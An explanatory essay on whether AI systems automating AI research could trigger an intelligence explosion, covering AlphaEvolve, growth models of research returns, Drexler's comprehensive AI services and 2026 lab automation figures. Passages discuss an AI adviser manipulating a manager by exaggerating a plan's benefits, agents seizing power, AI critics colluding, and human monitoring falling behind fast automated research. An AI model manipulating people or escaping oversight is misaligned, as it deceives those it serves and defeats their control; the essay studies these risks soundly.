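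Other companies have used AlphaEvolve to speed up their own AI models. Klarna, a payments company, says that it doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reports that its models of the forces between atoms now train and run about four times as fast. These figures come from the companies themselves, and Google published them to promote a product. They suggest that a single search can cut training time by far more than 1 per cent, at least on code that engineers have not already optimised as heavily as Gemini's. But faster training at Klarna doesn't improve AlphaEvolve, which gets better only through changes to Gemini, its chips or AlphaEvolve's own code. The 2026 announcement gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

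People still do an important part of the work. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, but each customer must provide the starting program and the test (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Writing a good test can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes programming software, says in Google's announcement that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

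### What a 1 per cent gain leads to

If AlphaEvolve makes Gemini cheaper to train, Google can train a better Gemini, which should make AlphaEvolve better at finding further savings. Whether this loop causes an intelligence explosion depends on how much further improvement each gain produces.

Suppose a saving of 1 per cent makes the search for the next saving 1 per cent more productive. The first gain then leads to an extra gain of 1 per cent of itself, or 0.01 per cent. That leads to 0.0001 per cent, and so on. The total is

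$$1+0.01+0.0001+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.01}\approx 1.01\text{ per cent}$$

The feedback is real, but it adds almost nothing. In general, if each gain returns a fraction *f* of itself, the total is the first gain divided by 1 − *f*:

| Fraction of each gain that returns | Total from a first gain of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The 0.01 is only an illustration. The true fraction could be higher, since AlphaEvolve also frees engineers for other work. Novikov and colleagues do not estimate the fraction, but they call the gains "moderate" and say that each turn of the loop takes months. They mention that each turn could be shortened by continually retraining the language model during the search, so that it learns from the programs it has just found. Other researchers have tried this on a smaller scale.

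A 1 per cent saving is also small compared with the field's ordinary progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that language models become twice as efficient to train about every six months, mainly because people find better methods. At that rate, researchers make training 1 per cent more efficient in less than three days.

### When growth speeds up

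The sum above follows a single gain, but AI research produces new gains all the time. Economists describe such a process with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *E* is the research effort that goes into improving it, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=\theta\,E^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of *S*. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and is less than 1 if they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

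While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all of it, doubling the software's efficiency would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* would grow in proportion to *S*. The right side of the equation would then be proportional to *S* to the power *λ* − *β*. Every improvement makes the next one come faster if *λ* is larger than *β*, while growth continues but slows down if *λ* is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research. In the long run, doubling the research effort doubles the software's efficiency *r* times, and growth accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1.

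Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. Suppose *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2 to the power 1 − *r* times as long as the one before:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Eleventh | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
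| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 96 months | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With *r* at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. There is a limit to how efficient a computer can be, so the equation must stop working at some point, but it could still describe an intelligence explosion until then.

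### Estimates of the returns

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Some of the best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, measured effort by the number of tests, and improvement by the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain in playing strength. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but a true value above 1 would not be surprising.

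Chess engines may be a poor guide to AI research, however. Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. Its median estimate of *r* was above 1 in all four, but it had only one average growth rate for each and could not rule out lower values. It found an *r* of only about 0.25 for the whole American economy.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for language models in two ways in a later Epoch AI post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, they got a result well above 1. But counting papers on language models misses useful ideas from elsewhere. The transformer, for instance, relies on a design feature that owes much to computer vision.

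Their other method used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. On their figures, staff grew about 2.3 times a year and spending on computing about 3.7 times, while training methods for language models became about three times as efficient. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight, because it takes up roughly that share of research spending. Using their growth rates, which they express continuously,

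$$r\approx\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx0.96$$

This is close enough to 1 that a small error in any input could move it to the other side of 1. The method also ignores academic research, which OpenAI draws on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, the true *r* would be higher.

Eth and Davidson, whose report Forethought published, are more confident that *r* is above 1. They argue that AI software has probably been improving faster than the number of researchers has grown. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated what would happen after AI took over all the research, with the number of chips fixed. It gave a chance of about 60 per cent that progress would then accelerate. It also gave a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress at the recent pace would fit into one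 year, and a 20 per cent chance for ten years.

These probabilities depend on ranges that the modellers chose for each input, so they reflect the modellers' judgement more than any measurement. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that many inputs were little better than guesses, and feared that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence. The direct estimates of *r* are more informative, but they don't settle whether *r* is above or below 1.

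### If experiments cannot keep up

The condition that *r* must exceed 1 assumes that research effort consists entirely of thinking. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Better software gives a company more AI researchers but no more chips.

In Ho and Whitfill's analysis, if chips count for two-thirds of the research effort and their number is fixed, only the remaining third grows with the software. Acceleration would then require *r* to exceed 3 rather than 1, and all their estimates of *r* are below 3. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, there is no explosion whatever the value of *r*.

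Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new training method halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This would help most if small experiments were enough. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and experiments at the leading companies have tended to grow as chips became more plentiful.

Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring this directly, for instance by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing their discoveries. They also point out that most such models describe AI becoming more numerous, whereas most people who fear an intelligence explosion imagine AI becoming smarter. Any number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing to research. A slightly smarter system might find an experiment that made a thousand others unnecessary,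 and there is no good way to represent that in the equation.

### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

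Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He wrote that the human brain is specialised for human life, just as an octopus's brain is for an octopus's life, and that a mathematical theorem shows no method can beat chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem covers worlds without any patterns, and that ours has many. One of his examples compared two programs that predict the tosses of a possibly biased coin. The first always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. The second learns from the tosses, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it would put the chance of heads at about 67 per cent. After a few hundred tosses, it would do nearly as well as the first program on that program's ideal coin, and it would also work on other coins. In the same way, people, unlike octopuses, can walk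 on the Moon, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it.

Chollet also argued that people owe their problem-solving mostly to civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions. He said no individual could build an AI cleverer than themselves, and he saw no reason why a single AI could. Yudkowsky answered that a single system can surpass what civilisation has achieved, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. He added that people combine their efforts badly. In 1999 Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with advice from four strong players.

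Chollet's best argument was that many things already improve themselves, but none explodes because some other part of the system always holds it back. Better factory robots help to make better robots, he wrote, and investors who make money have more to invest. He thought that science, the closest parallel to a self-improving AI, had made only linear progress despite its growing resources.

Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has long grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that self-improving systems never grow faster than linearly. But in an explosion the growth rate itself keeps rising, while exponential growth, which the equation gives when *r* is exactly 1, has a constant rate.

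Their disagreement is largely about how much of AI research is thinking. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, a thousandfold increase in thinking raises the total research effort only tenfold. Both numbers imply a dramatic acceleration at first, but they have different implications for whether it would continue. Neither number comes from an experiment.

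### Intel's example

In 2014 the writer Ramez Naam gave Intel as a real example of a system that improves itself. The company uses tens of thousands of people and a huge number of computers to design processors, then uses those processors to design the next ones. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so nobody could lay one out without design software. Naam argued that if tools that improve their successors were enough for an explosion, Intel should have produced one. Instead, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is fast, but the doubling did not speed up.

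The returns to chip research were high. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that keeping transistor counts doubling at this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had therefore doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, which suggests an *r* of around 5. Chip design still did not explode, because people were doing much of the research and faster computers did not produce more engineers. The industry also had to build ever more expensive factories.

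Intel's history therefore supports Chollet's point about bottlenecks, but only for as long as the bottlenecks remain. It shows that a tool can be essential to making its successor without determining how quickly the successor arrives. If AI could also do the engineers' part of the work, the outcome might be different, at least until the factories became the bottleneck. So far, Google's use of AlphaEvolve to design TPUs is much like Intel's use of its own chips, except that a language model now suggests some of the changes.

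### What a tool would need to run away

A task-specific tool could cause an intelligence explosion only if its task included improving AI, the improvements did not become harder to find too quickly, and no other step in the process limited the tool.

Unlike AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve is used to improve AI, although kernels and circuits are a small part of AI development. Nobody knows how quickly its improvements will run out, but other steps in development clearly limit its effect. People choose which code to improve, write the tests and decide what to release. Training the next Gemini takes months, and designing a new chip often takes years.

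Some of these steps would be hard to hand over to AlphaEvolve, because a new training method takes far longer to test than a kernel. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test each program, which is enough for a small model but far too little for one like Gemini. Also, if the search scores models on a fixed set of exam questions, it may find one that is good at those questions and little else.

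It is also debatable whether AlphaEvolve is a narrow tool. Its use is narrow, since it only improves code against a test, but its main part is a general-purpose language model, Gemini. Gemini's wide knowledge seems to matter, because the results got worse when Novikov and colleagues replaced the usual mix of models with a single small one. AlphaEvolve also did better than AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind program built only to find ways of multiplying matrices. For 4 by 4 matrices, AlphaTensor had improved on the 1969 method only in arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1.

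AlphaEvolve is thus evidence that a general-purpose model can speed up AI development when people give it a narrow job. It is weaker evidence that narrow tools could do so by themselves. To remove the remaining human steps, a company could use the same model to choose the problems and draft the tests, but the system would then no longer be a task-specific tool. With only narrow tools, the company would need one for each step and a way to make them work together.

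## Drexler's proposal: general capability from many task-focused services

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed, roughly, a set of task-focused tools that covers every step of AI development, and a way to make them work together. His report *Reframing Superintelligence*, about 200 pages long, is the fullest argument that advanced AI need not be a mind. Drexler wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom also worked. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had warned of a single AI agent that improves itself until nobody can control it. Drexler's alternative is *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each do a limited task for a person or another program. Together they would eventually cover every task people want done, including building new services.

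Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler several times, sees a parallel between it and Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo notes that Drexler promoted manufacturing with atomic precision in that work, rather than tiny machines that copy themselves.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler starts from the way people make AI. Research and development consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a worker who is good at everything. His argument then takes three steps:

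1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

By 2017, programs could tune the settings of a training run, find better formulas for adjusting a network's weights and design parts of new networks. People still had to define the range of options each program searched, and Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up testing those ideas.

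Once tools do much of this work, AI technology can improve itself without any program rewriting itself. Suppose one tool designs chips, another designs networks and a third tests the results. A better chip lets the other two run more trials, and a better network design may go into the next version of all three. Each tool stays fixed while people use it and other tools build its replacement, so the improvement takes place in the laboratory as a whole.

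Drexler thinks it would be harder to build all this into one self-modifying agent. The agent would still have to do everything a research laboratory does, and calling the work "self-improvement" does not make it simpler. He also points out that such an agent would have to be good at AI development before it became good at seizing power. Its makers would have weaker versions first and could use them for ordinary research. By the time anyone could build the agent, services might already be doing what people wanted it for.

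Drexler calls automated research "the most direct path to an intelligence explosion", though people sometimes take his proposal for an argument that tools are safe from runaway growth. He cites Good's definition and accepts that the feedback Good described could happen. He objects only to the assumption that it must happen inside an agent. He says this assumption has made people complacent, and cites Chollet's essay on why an explosion is impossible as an example. If the feedback doesn't require an agent, doubting that anyone can build an agent is little reason for comfort. Drexler thought the feedback had already begun and saw no obvious limit to how fast it could become.

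The three steps are logically valid, but the first assumes most of what is in dispute. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever do the most original research can reject that step. The conclusion also doesn't specify how fast AI would improve. Drexler did not estimate how quickly improvements become harder to find, which largely determines whether growth accelerates, and a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay all the others.

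### How much computing power it would take

Drexler did argue that a shortage of computing power was unlikely to slow things down. In 2017 a machine that could do about a million billion calculations a second cost $150,000. An image-recognition network that handled ten pictures a second needed about one hundred-thousandth of that. Drexler guessed that the same work would take up 1 per cent of a person's visual cortex, which is at least a tenth of the brain, and so about one-thousandth of the whole brain. The machine would then have 100 times the brain's capacity:

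$$\frac{\text{share of the brain}}{\text{share of the machine}}=\frac{1/1{,}000}{1/100{,}000}=100$$

He got about 1,000 for speech recognition and 100 for translation. By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a cell-by-cell emulation of a human brain would need about 10,000 such machines. Part of the gap exists because reproducing how neurons work takes more computing power than matching what they achieve. But his ratios depend on a guess about how much of the brain each task uses, and they come from tasks that machines already did well. Tasks that machines still couldn't do in 2019 may need far more computing power.

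### The slot that a mind fills

Drexler thinks so many researchers expected AI to be an agent because they were used to thinking of intelligence as something that minds have. Careful researchers avoid attributing human feelings to AI and model it as a *rational agent*. This agent gives each possible outcome a score, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Drexler points out that this model began as an idealised picture of a human decision-maker. It leaves out human values and limits but keeps the role that a mind plays in guiding one individual through the world, which he calls a "mind-shaped slot".

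Some assumptions about AI, he argues, really come from biology:

| | Living things | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where new abilities come from | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| What they learn from | Their own experience | Data pooled from many sources |
| How knowledge spreads | Teaching and imitation | Copying files |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Changing themselves | Necessary | Optional |
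| Acting in the world | Necessary | Optional |

An engineer could reject every idea from neuroscience and still fall into this kind of imitation by assuming that an advanced AI must be organised like a person, with one memory, one set of goals and an interest in its own survival.

Drexler accepts that people will build some systems that fit the rational-agent model, even though it began as a description of people. But he claims that most possible intelligent systems do not fit it, so a theory of AI risk based only on rational agents will miss both dangers and remedies.

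### Knowing a great deal and doing one thing

Drexler also argues that the word "intelligence" conflates learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for doing difficult work well. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories, colleagues would still recognise the engineer's intelligence. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. A company can train a system, freeze it and release it, as happens with self-driving cars. If each car meets a rare hazard once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 100,000 cars meets it about once an hour. The company can train one system on all those encounters and send the update to every car.

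A system can be very capable without changing as people use it. Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translator takes in a text, returns another text, and is then finished. To translate very well, it might need to know chemistry, history, sport and a good deal about human motives, but none of that knowledge requires it to pursue anything beyond the translation. In 2016 Google trained a single network on 12 pairs of languages, and sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside it, whatever language they were in. The network had learned more than which words match across languages, but it still only translated.

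Drexler expects competition to keep such systems focused on their tasks. A racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that did not make it faster. Likewise, if developers train a translator for quality and penalise it for every calculation, it will have no computing power to spare for plans of its own. This works only if the task has clear limits. The same pressure on a system told to maximise profit would make it better at doing so, by whatever means it found.

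Advice is a harder case than translation because it works by changing what people do. Suppose plan A would save a company £10 million and plan B would save £6 million, but the manager has a 30 per cent chance of accepting A and a 90 per cent chance of accepting B. If developers score an adviser on what the company actually saves, recommending B scores £5.4 million on average and recommending A only £3 million. The adviser could score higher still by exaggerating A's benefits until the manager agreed. Drexler proposes scoring each plan on what it would save if the manager followed it. The adviser then recommends A and gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

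This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that a tool's answers can work like actions. But developers would need to estimate what rejected plans would have achieved, which is often difficult. Drexler warns that customers may prefer the most appealing adviser to the most accurate one, so competition could bring the manipulation back.

### Fast research with people in charge

A company that wants to stay ahead may be tempted to remove people from the research process. Drexler replies that people can be involved in three ways, and only one of them causes delay:

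- *Participation* means doing some of the work, so the process has to wait for a person.
- *Guidance* means setting goals and judging results.
- *Monitoring* means watching what the systems produce and what resources they use, and stepping in if something looks dangerous.

Drexler adds that basic research, such as the search for a better training method, has no direct effect on the world outside the laboratory. Such research could therefore run very fast, while people took more time over the products they build with the results. AlphaEvolve already works somewhat like this, because people take no part in its search.

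If automated research produced a year's worth of changes in a week, the people monitoring it would either fall behind or, as Amdahl's law implies, slow it down. A laboratory also has to run new models to test them, so its research can affect the outside world if those models can reach outside systems.

Drexler concedes that AI services carry many other risks. They could help criminals and hostile governments, disrupt jobs and military security, and give people addictive products that harm them. They could also make it easier to build the self-improving agents that he considers unnecessary. He expected someone to build such agents eventually unless others actively prevented it, because many people dream of doing so. He hoped that a world with advanced services would by then be able to contain them.

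Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objected that this depends on which services arrive first. Helping to design a weapon may require only technical skill, while helping a society avoid disaster may require broad judgement. If so, the dangerous services would tend to come earlier, and nothing in Drexler's reasoning rules this out.

### One system or many

Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. But he thought that powerful services would each be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified system.

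One reason is that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He could not see how to split that between an "understanding" service and an "essay-writing" service. He accepted that an advanced AI might have separate parts, as a brain does, but expected training to find better divisions than human designers could. A network that learns a whole task often beats one that people have assembled from planned stages. He added that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain could be called one, and the word would no longer imply safety.

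He also pointed out that people use much the same mental abilities for nearly everything they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read, reason and plan, it may be cheaper to train those abilities once. A system that could also learn new tasks quickly would save the cost of training a new system for each task.

Drexler had answered much of this in the report. He wrote that the most capable things on Earth are organisations, and that they rely on specialists. A firm gains little by having its chemists also do the accounts. He expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. He also cited a translation network with thousands of small sub-networks, or "experts", and a component that chose a few of them for each fragment of text. During training, the experts came to specialise in different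 features of language, although nobody had assigned these specialities.

That example supports Ngo at least as much as Drexler. It shows that division of labour is useful, but the division arose inside one network during training, without people planning it. A company could gain all the advantages of specialisation this way without the separate, inspectable parts that Drexler was counting on for safety.

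### When services add up to an agent

A group of limited AI systems might together behave like an agent. Ngo imagined a company where one AI gives strategic advice, another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on the work of either. The company then has little reason to keep the executive, and the separate systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other scenarios.

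Drexler's report suggests why people might not hand strategic decisions to AI agents. In a financial market or a battle, a few seconds can matter, so people have a strong incentive to use agents. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and the stakes give people a reason to keep control of them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised the report, made a similar case in reply to Ngo. He expected people to treat an AI adviser much as he treated Google Maps, nearly always following its directions but checking that it had not chosen a closed road. Ngo answered that the AI would then be doing the chief executive's job, and the people would be more like a board of directors. Boards do dismiss chief executives, but they often learn of problems late and from the chief executive they are supposed to supervise.

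Drexler also gives a more formal reply. A group of rational agents does not have to behave like one rational agent. Suppose three planning services vote on plans A, B and C:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service | A | B | C |
| Second service | B | C | A |
| Third service | C | A | B |

Two of the three services prefer plan A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service's preferences are consistent, but no set of scores for the plans could reproduce the group's choices. Drexler thinks people can use such disagreement by having some systems propose plans and others compete to find faults. A single honest critic could then expose a deception. Collusion will be hard if the critics are fixed programs that keep no memory from one question to the next.

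This proves that a set of services need not act as one agent, but it does not rule out that a particular set will. Ngo's main worry was a service that coordinates the rest. It would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans, and it could use every other service for its own ends. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of limited services too, and Shah said that he would argue for this himself. The dispute then returns to whether planning can be divided into parts without losing too much. Drexler admitted that services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour and called for research on when this happens.

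### The forecast and what followed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared, and language models soon made part of the report look dated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, agrees with much of it but says that it neglected *foundation models*, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. The essay's author had the impression from the report that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though Drexler may not have meant that. A commenter on the essay went further and argued that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit, and that ChatGPT was already more unified than Drexler's readers would have expected.

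Ngo's prediction that shared abilities would favour shared training has therefore held up well. Gemini has drawn staff and attention away from AlphaFold, although AlphaFold was a clear success for a specialist system. The underlying models are more unified than Drexler expected, but many products built on them still have the task-focused structure he described. AlphaEvolve, for example, combines a language model with separate testing software and a database. The same model can write code in one product and answer medical questions in another when given different instructions and tools.

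This does weaken one of his safety arguments. Google's 2016 translation network could not have planned a cyberattack, because it could only translate. A general language model used as a translator may be able to plan one, and only its further training, instructions and limited access to other software keep it to translating.

Drexler revisited the report in 2023. He thought its abstract account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had foreseen. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but now saw that developers could adapt one general system to many narrow roles, and concluded that "generality facilitates specialization". He found some support for his separation of learning from acting, since the models had learned a great deal about the world from text alone, with little or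 no practice at acting in it.

Drexler also accepted that language models had significantly weakened, though not destroyed, his 2019 argument that packing broad abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated. General agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them. The models' lack of fixed goals did not reassure him much, because a system that can imitate many kinds of person can also play the part of a power-seeking machine, whether or not that serves any purpose of its own.

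Drexler still held that a powerful single agent would be riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable organisation of task-focused systems, and said he knew of no persuasive argument for preferring the single agent. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power. One reader replied that an agent that can simply be told to make money is worth a great deal to its owner, even if services could do all the useful work in the economy. Drexler had himself listed money-making agents in 2019 among the problems that his proposal left especially difficult.

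## AI laboratories automating their own research

Drexler expected people to automate AI research one task at a time, with a different system for each. The leading laboratories have been automating it since early 2025, but mostly with one kind of system, the coding agent. This is a general-purpose language model that can edit files, run programs and start other agents. The agents help build the next model, which becomes the basis for the next generation of agents. AlphaEvolve contributed to Gemini by improving a few kernels and circuits, whereas laboratories use coding agents in most of their daily work.

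### What the agents do

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to sort the text that its researchers' agents produced. In January 2026 the largest category was code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

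Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an example of work that agents have taken over. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days. Researchers used to take such problems to their colleagues. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments have seen attendance fall this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

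People at both companies still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach has reached a dead end. At OpenAI they also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

### What the laboratories' figures count

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

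In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, was also sceptical of such polls when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

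Anthropic has also reported a more direct measure, the share of its AI research work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the five months to August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they may overrate work like their own.

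Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it does not show how much faster the research goes. By Amdahl's law, if Claude's share took no time and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's example is the more than 800 fixes Claude delivered in April for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

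OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might run for eight hours on a task that would take a person an hour, or on one that would take a week.

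Between January and July, OpenAI's agents generally became more successful at researchers' tasks, according to an automatic classifier. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required someone to step in at least once. Such agents can save researchers a lot of time, but they cannot yet run the whole research cycle by themselves.

### Tests of research skill

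Anthropic gives each new model the same test: speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up 52-fold. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, working on code that was already heavily tuned.

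The company has also given agents a more open-ended problem, which is to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60 per cent on its own, and the strong model scores 80 per cent when it learns from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent with only the weak model's help closes half the gap. In the actual experiment, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

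To test judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. It chose the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

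Anthropic picked those moments because the researchers had made mistakes, which favours the models. The company therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The models' judgement seems to be improving, but these results don't show that it is better than the researchers'.

Researchers outside the laboratories have also found weaknesses. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI carry out research by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists poor research taste and poor execution among the problems found in those attempts. Four attempts are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that AI is still bad at carrying out research as well as at choosing good questions.

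### Why faster coding has not doubled the pace

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on that model's abilities and risks, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that the company can attribute to AI. Staff who say they produce four times as much could still be right about their own output, because research also takes computing power. If people's work makes up a third of the total research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's weights, quadrupling it multiplies the total by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, which is less than a doubling.

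When AI speeds up one step of research, another step becomes the bottleneck. At Anthropic, engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had also grown, so AI agents don't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and slow progress.

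Ramez Naam, who made the argument about Intel in 2014, thinks the 2026 data show no intelligence explosion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop in July 2025 that some observers see AI's role in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at such work. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher could direct much more of this work than before. This is a good argument that AI will make research faster, but an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large.

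### Does each gain pay for the next?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether it does. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more researchers or chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. The growth condition based on *r* counted only the number of AI researchers. Their version also accounts for AI becoming more capable, which Ho and Whitfill had found that most such models leave out. Whitfill is one of the paper's nine authors.

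They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their calculation has three steps:

1. A model that scores one point higher raises total research effort by some fraction *x*. This effort includes people, agents and the chips used for experiments.
2. The extra effort makes training more efficient. Effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort brings 1 per cent more efficiency.
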